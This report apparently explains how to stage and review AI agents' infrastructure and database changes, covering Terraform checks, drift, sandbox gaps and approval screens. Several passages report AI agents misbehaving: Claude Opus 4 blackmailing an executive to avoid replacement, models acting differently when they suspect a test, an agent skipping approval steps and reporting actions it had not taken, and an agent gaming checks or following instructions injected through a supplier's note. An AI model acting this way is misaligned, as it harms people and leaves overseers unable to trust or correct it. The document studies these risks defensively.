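- The check rejects any plan that would delete a database, a disk or a storage bucket. Terraform lists a replacement as two actions, "delete" and "create", so a rule that looks only for plain deletions would miss the encryption change. The rule also has to read the list of actions. In the planned final state, the new, empty database looks like any other database.
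- The check rejects any plan that would give the database a public address or open its firewall to the whole internet.
- The check estimates the monthly cost and rejects plans above a fixed amount. This would catch an agent that ordered a server ten times too large, but not charges that depend on later use, such as network traffic.

Unknown values weaken all such checks. *Computed/ Known after apply values in Hashicorp Sentinel*, a post based on experience helping Sentinel users, traces a very large share of their problems to values that don't exist until after the changes are applied. If a firewall rule's address range is unknown, the check should send the plan to a person, because a check that treats the missing value as harmless would let the plan through.

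The agent must not be able to edit the rules. Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting, as Spacelift explains, makes Terraform stop with an error if a plan would delete the resource. But this setting is in the same files that the agent edits. If the agent removes the database's whole description, it removes the protection too, and Terraform plans to delete the database. The separate check would still catch the deletion.

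Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, put similar checks inside the drafting process. Several agents with different roles write Terraform files, and their system, MACOG, accepts the result only if

$$v_{\text{schema}} = 1,\quad v_{\text{policy}} = 1,\quad v_{\text{deploy}} = 1,\quad v_{\text{cost}} \le B$$

The first three conditions require the files to be valid, the files to comply with the company's rules, and a trial deployment in a sandbox to succeed. The last requires the estimated cost to be within the budget B. When a check fails, MACOG turns the failure into a specific edit and tries again.

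MACOG reportedly scored 74.02 with GPT-5 on a benchmark of infrastructure tasks, compared with 54.90 for a method that only gave the model similar examples. However, the caption of the table that compares the models describes MACOG's scores as "placeholder values", so they are not good evidence that it works. The quality of the checks also matters more when an agent can make repeated attempts, because an agent that keeps editing until every check passes may end up with a change that exploits a gap in them.

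### Applying whatever people have merged

In a pattern called GitOps, the agent edits the files in a Git repository and opens a pull request, but never runs the apply command. Once somebody merges the pull request, a separate program called a controller fetches the merged files and makes the live system match them. Argo CD, a widely used controller for Kubernetes, can run inside the production cluster, so neither the agent nor the system that runs its tests needs production credentials.

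Permission to merge then becomes as sensitive as a production password. An agent that can merge its own pull request can change production without connecting to it. The company should require a person's approval for merges into the main branch. If the repository also contains the automatic checks, somebody responsible for those checks must approve changes to them.

By default, Argo CD's automatic mode leaves a live resource in place when its description is removed from the repository. If the company turns on "pruning", Argo CD deletes the resource. Undoing the merge would then restore the description, and Argo CD would recreate the resource, but without its data.

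The controller can also undo an emergency repair. With "self-healing" turned on, Argo CD reverses changes that people make directly to the live system. This keeps the system consistent with the files, but an administrator who fixes a fault by hand may see it return within minutes. With self-healing off, the repair stays, but the files no longer match the live system.

### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is a difference between a system's recorded configuration and its actual one. Suppose that on a busy evening the shop's administrator moves the orders database to a larger server through Amazon's website and forgets to update the files. A week later, the agent raises the connection limit in the files. Terraform compares the files with the actual server and proposes two changes: raising the limit and moving the database back to the smaller server. If the administrator approves the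 whole plan, the database will have to handle three times as many connections with less memory.

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, interviewed staff at a large cloud provider about why engineers make changes outside the infrastructure-as-code files. Some engineers were fixing an urgent fault, and others had turned on extra logging to find a bug. Others were trying out settings to improve performance, which is quicker on a dashboard than through a new deployment each time. These changes were valid at the time, but nobody copied them back into the files.

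The shop can respond to the unexpected line in its plan in three ways. It can update the files to specify the larger server, which is probably right here. It can let Terraform reverse the change. Or it can make Terraform ignore that setting, using an option described in HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. That option is meant for settings that another program manages, and using it for the server's size would also hide any later mistake. Terraform also has a "refresh-only" mode, which updates the record without changing any resources. This doesn't correct the files, so the next ordinary plan would again include a change back to the smaller server.

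A plan can miss drift when Terraform doesn't check every resource in the live system. HashiCorp reports that companies with many resources often tell Terraform not to read the live system, or to plan for only a few resources, because reading each resource takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit the number of requests. It warns that skipping the read can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan, and that routinely planning for only a few resources can leave drift undetected. Reviewers therefore need to know which options produced the plan, and the release service should compute the plan itself rather than accept a printout from the agent.

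#### Using an agent to update the files

Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system that uses an agent to write outside changes back into the Terraform files. Whether an engineer uses a website, a command or Terraform, the change reaches the provider as an API call, and the provider keeps a log of those calls. NSync works from this log:

1. It discards calls that only read information, along with repeated attempts and irrelevant details.
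2. A language model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. The names of the calls can be misleading. "CreateTags", for example, adds labels to an existing resource.
3. Fixed rules reduce the labelled calls to the changes that lasted. If somebody attached a disk and later detached it, the two calls cancel out.
4. The agent edits the Terraform files. A read-only tool shows it which differences remain, and another prompts it to review its own edits.
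5. After a successful repair, the agent can save what it learned about the project for next time.

NSync never applies its edits, because a mistaken test could damage the live system. Its output is a proposed change that people can review, which makes it a good fit for staging.

To test NSync, Yang and colleagues created 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, which had between 47 and 1,930 resources. They based most of the cases on Amazon's own guides to common maintenance tasks. They deployed each change from a second copy of the project with its own record, so the first copy had no trace of it. The second copy also gave them the correct answer. They counted a repair as correct if Terraform then proposed nothing except adding existing resources to its record.

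NSync was correct on the first attempt in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a general agent using the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given three attempts, NSync was correct at least once in 97% of cases and the general agent in 71%. The first-attempt results are more relevant to a company, which has no known correct answer to check three attempts against. The model dates from early 2025, so newer models might do better with or without NSync.

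Drift can mislead the reader of a plan. Terraform's plan would have reversed the outside changes, and the general agent sometimes concluded that applying it would fix the problem. NSync instead has a tool that shows only the resources that differ and where the files describe them. When Yang and colleagues removed this tool, NSync's three-attempt score on one project fell from 98% to 60%, close to the general agent's 57%.

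NSync treats every outside change as one that should stay. If an engineer opened a firewall port to investigate a fault and forgot to close it, NSync would write the open port into the permanent configuration. Yang and colleagues leave deciding which changes to reverse to future work, so for now a person has to do it.

#### RIVA and misleading tools

An agent looking for drift relies on tools that may return wrong or incomplete information. An empty log might mean that nothing went wrong or that the program fetching the logs is broken. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two agents. One chooses a property to verify, such as whether a server is reachable. The other checks it with a tool, then checks it again in a different way. The first agent can reach a conclusion only after a set number of different checks.

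Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud systems with deliberate faults. They made either the log tool or the metrics tool return empty text without an error. These were the average success rates, in per cent:

| System | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| RIVA, one check per property | 27.7 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
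| RIVA, two checks | 43.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| RIVA, three checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a tool was broken, requiring two checks raised RIVA's average success rate from 27.3% to 50.0%. Requiring three reduced it to zero because AIOpsLab didn't offer three different ways to check the same thing, so RIVA kept looking until it ran out of steps. A practical version should report lower confidence when it can't find another check.

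These results don't clearly show that RIVA detects misleading tools. The single agent did about as well with a broken tool as with working ones, and RIVA did better with a broken tool, which suggests that chance or some other effect influenced the results. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the improvement with working tools to dividing the work between two agents. But the version with one check also divided the work and did no better than the single agent. The tasks involved finding faults in running systems, not comparing those systems with their configuration files, so they tested drift detection only indirectly.

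It is still sensible to check important facts twice, provided the two checks use different sources. Two Terraform commands that read the same faulty record can return the same wrong answer. Querying the cloud provider directly for which databases exist would be a better second check.

### The DataTalks.Club database

A missing record led to the destruction of the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev explains that he was moving another project's website to Amazon's cloud. Claude Code advised him to keep that project separate, but he added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

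On the evening of February 26, 2026, events went as follows:

1. At about 10 p.m., Grigorev had the agent run Terraform's plan and apply commands on his new computer. The record was in a file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the database, the network or anything else that already existed. It proposed to create them all.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the apply, but Terraform had already created some of them. He asked the agent to find these duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those.
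3. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. That folder held the older record that the agent then put in place of the current one.
4. At about 11 p.m., the agent ran "terraform destroy", which deleted the production database, network, servers and load balancers.

Terraform followed its record both times. The first record was missing the production system, which led to the duplicates. The second contained the production system, but it was older, so it presumably didn't contain the duplicates that Grigorev wanted to delete.

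`terraform destroy` ordinarily shows a plan and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips this confirmation. If he had required a saved plan first, an automatic rule against deleting databases would have rejected that plan. Grigorev teaches Terraform in his courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, but his experience wasn't enough to prevent the accident.

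The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. While Amazon's staff worked to restore it, Grigorev rebuilt much of the rest fairly quickly from his Terraform files, which described the network and the servers but didn't contain the students' work. After Amazon restored its hidden snapshot, one table alone contained 1,943,200 rows, and the platform came back online.

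Grigorev then moved the record to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one computer. He also began keeping backups that Terraform doesn't manage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud. Every night, a program creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. He points out that somebody could still turn off deletion protection with a command.

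His agents may no longer run Terraform commands or write Terraform files. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. The ban on writing files is stricter than staging requires. An agent can safely edit copies of the files if it has neither the production record nor Amazon credentials, because "terraform destroy" would then have no production resources to delete.

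## Why a change that works in the sandbox can fail in production

Suppose the shop's agent tests the new connection limit, every test passes, and the administrator approves the change. Each connection uses about 10 megabytes of memory, so 300 connections need 3 gigabytes. The live server is smaller than the one in the sorting example and has only 2 gigabytes free for connections. This time nobody ran a load test, and the test server never opens more than five connections, which need only 50 megabytes. In production, memory runs out at about the 200th connection, during the busiest hour of the week, and the operating system may kill the database to free memory. If it does, no customers can order, which is worse than the waits some of them had under the old limit.

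The agent edited the right line, the diff showed the edit correctly, and the test results were accurate. But the fault appears only under a condition that never occurred on the test server, so repeating the same tests wouldn't have found it.

### Load and timing

Load is hard to reproduce because it comes from many people and programs doing different things at once. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes eight database incidents within ten days in a company's system for sending marketing messages. The project's tests, about 182,000 lines, covered 84% of the code's lines. The agent, Claude Code, could read all the code and run it against a local database.

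Five of the eight incidents arose only when many processes used the live database at once. In all five, the agent's first explanation or fix was wrong, and correcting it took new evidence from production. The first fix held in two of the other three incidents and relieved only the symptom in the third.

One of the five involved a lock meant to stop two workers from handling the same batch of messages. Workers sometimes failed to release it, and the program didn't detect the failure. The system used PgBouncer, which lets many clients share a small number of database connections. When a worker closed its transaction, PgBouncer could give its connection to another client, so the worker's unlock request went out on a connection that didn't hold the lock. The agent first proposed checking whether the unlock had succeeded, but the fix that worked was to keep the transaction open so that the worker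 kept its connection. A test with a single worker on its own connection would have passed with or without the fix.

Timing faults depend on the order in which operations run. In one incident, a clean-up job interfered with the step that selects customers for messages. A test that runs the two one after the other can pass every time. The evidence also disappears quickly. Pinto's agent could write a query about current locks, but a colleague had to run it, and by then the lock might be gone.

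Pinto worked at the company and directed the agent himself. A DeepSeek model handled about 79% of the agent's requests, and a different model might have made fewer wrong guesses. Because Pinto selected incidents rather than changes, his report doesn't show how often a tested change fails. It is better evidence of which faults can remain in a well-tested project.

### Data

A staging database is usually smaller and tidier than the live one. In PostgreSQL, creating an index in the ordinary way blocks changes to the table until the index is complete. Building the index takes a fraction of a second on a test table of 1,000 orders, but it could take minutes on a table with tens of millions of rows, and nobody could place an order until it finished. PostgreSQL can also build an index without blocking orders, but this takes longer, and a failed attempt leaves an invalid index that somebody has to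 remove.

A small table can also make a useful index look useless. PostgreSQL chooses the way of finding rows that it estimates will be fastest, and for a tiny table that is often reading the whole table. The agent might then remove a good index from its proposal because the test queries didn't get faster.

Old production records contain exceptions that invented test data lacks. Suppose an agent adds a unique index on order reference numbers, so that two orders can't have the same one. The change works in staging but fails in production because two orders from years ago share a number.

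Pinto's first incident was a problem of volume. One step loaded all of a campaign's recipients into memory at once, and the operating system repeatedly killed the program. A test with a few hundred recipients would probably have passed, but the system's largest campaign run had created 331,000 entries in the message queue. A quick fix, raising the memory limit from 2 to 4 gigabytes, stopped the crashes but exposed the next fault, a lock time-out.

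### Permissions, versions and settings

The shop deliberately gives its agent more permissions in staging than the release service has in production. The agent's script might install a database extension before it creates the index. This works in staging, where the agent can change anything, but fails in production, where the release service may only create the index and change the limit. If the script doesn't run as a single transaction, the steps completed before the failure stay in place. The shop can prevent this failure by running the last staging test under an account with exactly the release service's permissions.

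Versions and settings can differ between the sandbox and production without anyone intending it. One cause is configuration drift. Another is that teams often upgrade staging first, so the agent may test against a newer database version than the one customers use.

Settings can be hard to find because they are often outside the code. In one of Pinto's incidents, the system was sending messages too slowly, and measurements refuted six of the agent's explanations. Raising a limit in the production deployment settings from five to eight pairs per cycle eventually fixed the problem, with no change to the code. An agent that tests with the default settings may never run into such a limit.

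### The June 2025 study of deployable infrastructure code

Some of these differences show up as soon as somebody tries to deploy a change in a real cloud account. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how many faults such an attempt finds after cheaper checks have passed. They asked six language models to write configuration files, called templates, for Amazon's CloudFormation. There were 153 tasks covering 58 Amazon services. Each template went through three stages:

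1. Format. A program called yamllint checks the punctuation and layout of the file.
2. Static check. A program called cfn-lint checks whether CloudFormation recognises the resource types and properties in the template.
3. Live deployment. Amazon's software creates the resources in a sandbox account, and the researchers then delete them.

On the first attempt, an average of 24.6% of templates passed all three stages, with a range of 20.8% to 30.2% across models. Of the templates that passed the first two stages, 42.7% failed the third. Zhang and colleagues don't give first-attempt pass rates for each stage, but if the 42.7% failure rate also applied to first attempts, about 43 in every 100 templates would pass the first two stages and about 25 would deploy.

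The most common error, 14.7% of the total, appeared only in the live stage. The template required a value, such as the name of a network or a login key, and didn't supply one. Zhang and colleagues think the models generated the templates as if these resources already existed. Other templates named a resource that didn't exist. A static check can't find such an error because the template is well formed and the check doesn't look in the account to see whether the network exists. It also can't detect that a machine image has been retired or that Amazon doesn't offer a service in the chosen region.

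People make such mistakes too. *Compared to What?* (2026), which concerns the security of infrastructure code, argues that error counts for models mean little without a human result from the same tools. Zhang and colleagues' search for example templates incidentally provides a rough one. Of 850 public templates of suitable size, 465 passed the static check, and only 200 of those remained after a trial deployment, a loss of 57% compared with the models' 42.7%. The comparison isn't fair to the human authors, whose templates may have been old or written for their own accounts, but it shows that a static check misses many deployment failures whoever writes the code.

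The live stage was itself a sandbox, an empty Amazon account with the default limits. No template could fail there because a name was taken or because other projects had used up the server quota. But some of the missing values would cause little trouble in the shop, which already has a network and a login key to fill in. The 42.7% could therefore be too low or too high for a working company.

The models improved when they received the error messages and tried again. On average, they produced a deployable template for 51.6% of tasks within five attempts and 70.7% within ten. The best model, Claude 3.5, reached 91.6% within ten. But a template that deploys may still be wrong. In a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the final templates contained all the resources and settings the user asked for. Among deployable templates to which any security rules applied, only 8.4% passed all of them. An agent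 can learn from error messages how to get a template accepted, but Amazon doesn't return an error when the template creates the wrong thing.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages no longer show what current models achieve. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) reviews later tests and finds that syntax is no longer the main obstacle for the leading models. This makes the lightweight stages less useful, because the remaining faults are increasingly ones they can't detect.

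*SWE-InfraBench* (2026) is closer to the shop's task, since its 100 tasks are changes to existing infrastructure code instead of new templates. But it grades the changes with unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately and don't show whether a live account would accept the change. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses an emulated cloud, a program that imitates Amazon's services on an ordinary computer. An emulator is cheaper and safer than a real account, but it can accept requests that Amazon would reject.

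### When a language model plays the service

When a service has no test version or charges for every call, developers can write a small program that imitates it or have a language model make up its replies. ToolEmu, a 2023 system, used a language model this way so that researchers could look for risky behaviour in agents without building every tool. Developers now also use simulated tools to train agents, and have begun to measure how accurate the simulations are.

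*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 small simulated systems, such as one that manages mutual funds. Each model received the system's current data, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The researchers then ran the code and compared the results with the predictions.

The models correctly predicted the resulting data for 99% to 100% of calls that changed nothing, but for only 10% to 23% of calls that changed something. Accuracy fell from between 36% and 72% with one change, depending on the model, to 4% or less with five.

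When a call made at least three changes and the model got the data wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. The agent under test would see no sign of the error. In the shop, a simulated hosting provider might reply that the larger plan is active while its own data still shows the old amount of memory. The models also tended to miss side effects, such as the e-mail that a help desk sends whenever somebody saves a notice. Effects of this kind are what a staging test most needs to reveal.

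This test was strict, counting a prediction as wrong if any detail differed, including times of day that nobody could have known in advance. But it also made the task easier by giving the models the tool's code, which an outside provider would rarely share. The models answered without extended reasoning, so models that reason first may do better. The results are a good reason not to rely on a simulated service's data, but the exact percentages may not apply to a particular service.

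Simulated tools can also get error messages wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace messaging and document service. Half of those calls had failed. A simulator built only from the documentation returned generic errors instead of the service's own codes. An agent tested on it wouldn't practice distinguishing temporary failures, which it should retry, from refusals, which it should report.

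A check on a simulator can share the simulator's faults. *SynthTools* (2025) combined some manual inspection with a language model that judged thousands of simulated replies. A judge that doesn't know the real service may approve a reply because it looks plausible. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) tells the simulating model to produce "reasonable results" when it has no reference data. This is acceptable for training an agent on varied situations, but a staging test needs the result the real provider would return.

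Comparing simulated replies with real ones is more reliable. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does this for each reply, checking format, facts, consistency with earlier calls, and the handling of errors and empty results. *C-World* (2026) can use the live service and add time-outs and unexpected changes. Live calls give accurate replies but can have real effects, so the shop could use them to look up a plan's memory size but not to order the plan. If the provider offers a test mode, that is usually the better choice, because the provider maintains both the service and its imitation.

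### Agents that treat the situation as a test

An agent may also behave differently in a sandbox because it concludes that nothing there is real. This matters less for staging than for other uses of a sandbox, because the release service applies a fixed script that creates the same index whatever the agent believed when writing it. The exception is a script that checks where it is running and acts differently in production. Reviewers can look for such checks.

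The problem is more serious if a company watches an agent in a sandbox, is satisfied with its behaviour, and then gives it direct access to production. The company is relying on the agent to behave the same way in both places.

A 2025 experiment reported in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* shows how large the difference can be. Claude Opus 4 managed e-mail at a fictional company. It learned that an executive was about to replace it with another model, and that the same executive was having an affair. Its instructions told it to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it gave these answers:

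| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| It was in a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It didn't decide | 13.8% | Not reported |

This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. The model reached its own conclusion in each run, and whatever led it to call the situation real might also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

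*Value Leakage* (2026) gives better causal evidence because the researchers controlled the cue. They measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a sentence telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Adding the sentence greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. Most sandboxes give a weaker hint than that, though a server named "staging" comes fairly close.

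In both experiments, the models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models can also behave worse, complying more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. An agent in the shop's sandbox might empty a table to make a test pass because the data is only a copy. If the script it handed over included that step, the release service would empty the live table too.

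#### How realistic a simulation looks to a model

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can distinguish a simulation from real use. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the users and tools for the model under test. They then gave another copy of the tested model two transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't distinguish them, it would pick the simulated one about half the time.

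| Model | Simulation won | After the simulation was revised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

To revise the simulation, the researchers had a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated step before it was used. In separate coding scenarios, they ran the tested model inside an ordinary coding product such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the other models stayed at 3% or below.

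In the revised simulations, scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Suspicion can't explain all of this, because the revisions also made the scenarios longer and the harmful requests subtler. In the longer workflows, Opus 4.8 more often skipped approval steps and reported actions it hadn't taken. A company that tests an agent only on short, simple tasks might not see this behaviour.

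#### How far this applies to routine IT work

The blackmail figures don't apply to an agent adding an index. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, none of the 16 models it tested resorted to blackmail. In a later post, Anthropic writes that a simulated failure should count as evidence about real use only to the extent that a similar situation could plausibly arise there and the model would behave the same way in it. Many database tasks give an agent a reason to skip a slow approval step, though few give it a reason to blackmail anybody.

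Agents may also be less likely to suspect a test when the work is routine. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. If this holds more widely, a request to raise a connection limit should seem ordinary even on a test server. A staging environment also returns output from real programs, whereas Petri's tool results are made up.

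Models seldom mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested 15 models, they did so in 0.9% of cases when the experiment's hints came through tools and 2.7% when the hints came from the user. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such mentions very rare, but says models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it. A company therefore can't rule out the problem by searching the agent's reasoning for the word "test". *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models directly, using 746 transcripts of tests and real use. This shows whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether it acts differently as a result.

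For routine work, vague instructions are probably a more common reason for an agent to behave differently in production. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines requests that don't specify the operation, its target or its scope. If the administrator asks an agent to "clear the old orders table" and staging has only one such table, the agent finds the right one. Production has two, and the accountants still use one of them, so the agent has to guess and can choose the wrong table whether or not it suspects a test.

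### The arithmetic of an imperfect test

How much a sandbox helps depends on how many faults it exposes. Suppose, for illustration, that agents draft 1,000 changes, 5% of them are faulty, and the sandbox never rejects a good change.

| | Sandbox exposes 80% of faults | Sandbox exposes 40% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes drafted | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty changes stopped | 40 | 20 |
| Changes that pass | 960 | 980 |
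| Faulty changes among them | 10 | 30 |
| Faulty share of those that pass | 1.0% | 3.1% |

In general, if p is the share of changes that are faulty and s is the share of faults that the sandbox exposes, then

$$\text{faulty share of the changes that pass} = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

Of the two sandboxes, the one that resembles production less closely lets through three times as many faulty changes, yet each passes at least 96% of the changes it tests. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a sandbox catches faults. A team can learn more by checking which of its past production faults the sandbox would have exposed.

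False alarms would mainly waste time. If the first sandbox also rejected a tenth of the good changes, the faulty share would rise only from 1.0% to 1.2%, but the agents or their reviewers would have to recheck 95 good changes.

Repeated attempts have a larger effect. If the agents revise the 40 rejected changes until all of them pass, and 10 of the revised versions still contain a fault the sandbox can't expose, then 20 of the 1,000 approved changes are faulty. That is 2.0%, twice the share in the table.

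The number of faulty changes that reach production also depends on how many changes a shop makes. Suppose 5% of a shop's changes are faulty and its sandbox exposes 80% of those faults. If agents make changes so easy to draft that the shop goes from 1,000 a year to 5,000, the sandbox will let through 50 faulty ones. The original 1,000 changes would have included the same number with no sandbox.

An average also doesn't show which faults get through. A sandbox might expose every misspelled setting but no memory shortages. In that case, most of the faulty changes that pass would fail under load, when the most customers are using the shop.

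### Making the sandbox more faithful

A team can copy more of production into the sandbox or give the agent read-only access to production. Both can expose customers' data, and no single method covers every difference between the sandbox and production.

#### Masked copies of data

A masked copy is a copy of the live database in which a program has replaced names, addresses and other personal details with invented ones. It has a realistic number of rows, so the shop could measure how long the index takes to build and whether the order queries get faster. The program has to replace each customer's details in the same way everywhere, or the orders no longer match the customers who placed them.

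Masked data can still identify customers. A postcode, a date and an unusual purchase may together identify one person, and delivery notes may contain names that the masking program doesn't recognise. A column added last week may have no masking rule yet. Masking can also remove the faults that the team wants to find, for example by replacing badly formatted phone numbers with tidy ones. For the index, the shop could instead invent orders, with the same number of rows and a similar spread of values. This would avoid most of the privacy risk but leave out the oddities in the real data.

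A database branch needs masking too. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) accordingly adds a separate control over which data may enter or leave the branch.

#### Replayed traffic

A team can record the requests from a busy hour and send them to the staging environment at the same pace. This tests load and some timing faults, as long as the staging server has as much memory as the live one. Renting a matching server for a few hours may be cheap for a small shop, but a company with hundreds of servers would have to match them all, which may be expensive. The database also has to start from a copy made when the recording began, or customers will appear to pay for orders that don't exist.

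Recorded requests can contain passwords, addresses and the tokens that keep customers signed in. The team has to replace these with working test values. It also has to disconnect payments and e-mail first, or the replay could charge customers a second time.

A replay of recorded traffic doesn't reproduce how people react. When a page is slow, real customers reload it and add to the load, but the replay sends the same requests regardless. Pinto proposes a replay system for investigating incidents like the ones he describes, but he hasn't tested it.

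#### Read-only access to production

With read-only access, the agent can look up the live settings, software versions, table sizes and free memory. This method takes the fewest resources of the three and is the best way to find differences in configuration, but the agent can't use it to test a change. Lack of access to live information contributed to all five load-related incidents in Pinto's report, so giving agents more access may prevent several failed fixes.

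Read-only access can still cause harm. A badly written query can slow the live database for everyone, so the agent's login needs a time limit on each query. Even a list of running queries can include customers' e-mail addresses, because applications often put them in the query text. A service that returns only a fixed set of figures is safer than a login that accepts any query, though someone has to add any new figure the agent needs.

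| Method | Differences it reduces | Main cost | Main privacy risk | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked copy | Data | Storage, and keeping the masking rules up to date | Somebody may identify customers from what remains | Load, outside services |
| Replayed traffic | Load, some timing | A full-sized server and a matching copy of the data | Recorded passwords, tokens and addresses | How customers react, rare coincidences |
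| Read-only access | Settings, versions, permissions | Building and limiting the access | The agent may read live customer data | Anything that appears only when the change runs |

Practitioners disagree about how much such improvements can achieve. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) reviews advice on chaos engineering, which means deliberately causing faults to see how a system copes. Some authors advise experimenting only before production, where a mistake does less harm. Others reply that no test environment has the real load. The review favors experimenting in production if the team can control the faults it causes. That condition is hard to meet with a single orders database, where one bad setting affects every customer. In systems with several servers, a canary release can limit the harm.

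The shop doesn't need a perfect copy to find its memory problem. With read-only access, the agent could have looked up how much memory each connection uses and how much is free, then calculated that 300 connections at 10 megabytes each would need more than the 2 gigabytes available. A test with 300 open connections on a full-sized server costs more, but it would also reveal problems that nobody had thought to check for.

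## What human reviewers see and what they catch

The shop's tests missed the memory shortage, so the administrator is the last person who can find it before customers do. Whether the administrator finds it depends on what the approval request shows and how many other requests they have already read.

### Four things a person may approve

A request may show a single command, a list of steps the agent intends to take, a diff of what the agent changed in the sandbox, or that diff together with test results and a way back. Suppose the agent made several mistakes in the orders change. The administrator could find different ones in each form:

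| What the administrator approves | In the orders example | A mistake it can reveal | A mistake it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command | Run the index script on a named database | The agent picked the wrong database | Anything inside the script |
| A list of intended steps | Raise the limit, tell the support team, add the index | The notice goes out before anyone has checked the database | The agent typed 3,000 instead of 300 |
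| A diff of effects | The limit changes from 100 to 3,000, and so does a line nobody mentioned | The wrong number and the extra edit | The server hasn't enough memory for the new limit |
| A diff with test results and a way back | The same, plus a load test and the steps for restoring the old file | The memory shortage, or a missing backup | The connection limit never caused the time-outs |

Reviewers learn the least from a command, because its effects often depend on files that aren't on the screen. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 incidents they collected.

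A list of steps is easier to read, but it describes what the agent intends to do, and a language model can make a bad plan sound reasonable. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide to agents that plan a whole task before starting it, warns that such plans can be "convincingly wrong". It cites an experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju in which people who helped with the planning didn't consistently improve the plan and sometimes added errors. People were better at judging a concrete action, such as an e-mail the agent was about to send.

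The guide nevertheless recommends that an expert approve the whole plan when the stakes are highest. This makes sense if the plan is concrete enough to check. "Tune the database for more traffic" is too vague. An expert can check a plan that Terraform computes because it lists each resource and setting. With staging, the reviewer can also judge the results from the copy.

Passing tests can also create false confidence. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counts 6,973 patches for the web framework Django that had passed their tests. A stricter set of verdicts rejected 1,162 of them, about one in six, so reviewers still have to read the diff when the tests pass.

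### An experiment with four approval screens

An action awaiting approval can look harmless when the fault lies in the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are acceptable, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

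Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
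| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence that combines them | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the combined sentence that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still has to compare this with the instructions to see that it breaks the rule.

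Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The combined sentence may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log could be chance. After adjustment, the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 more. The sentence made no difference where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

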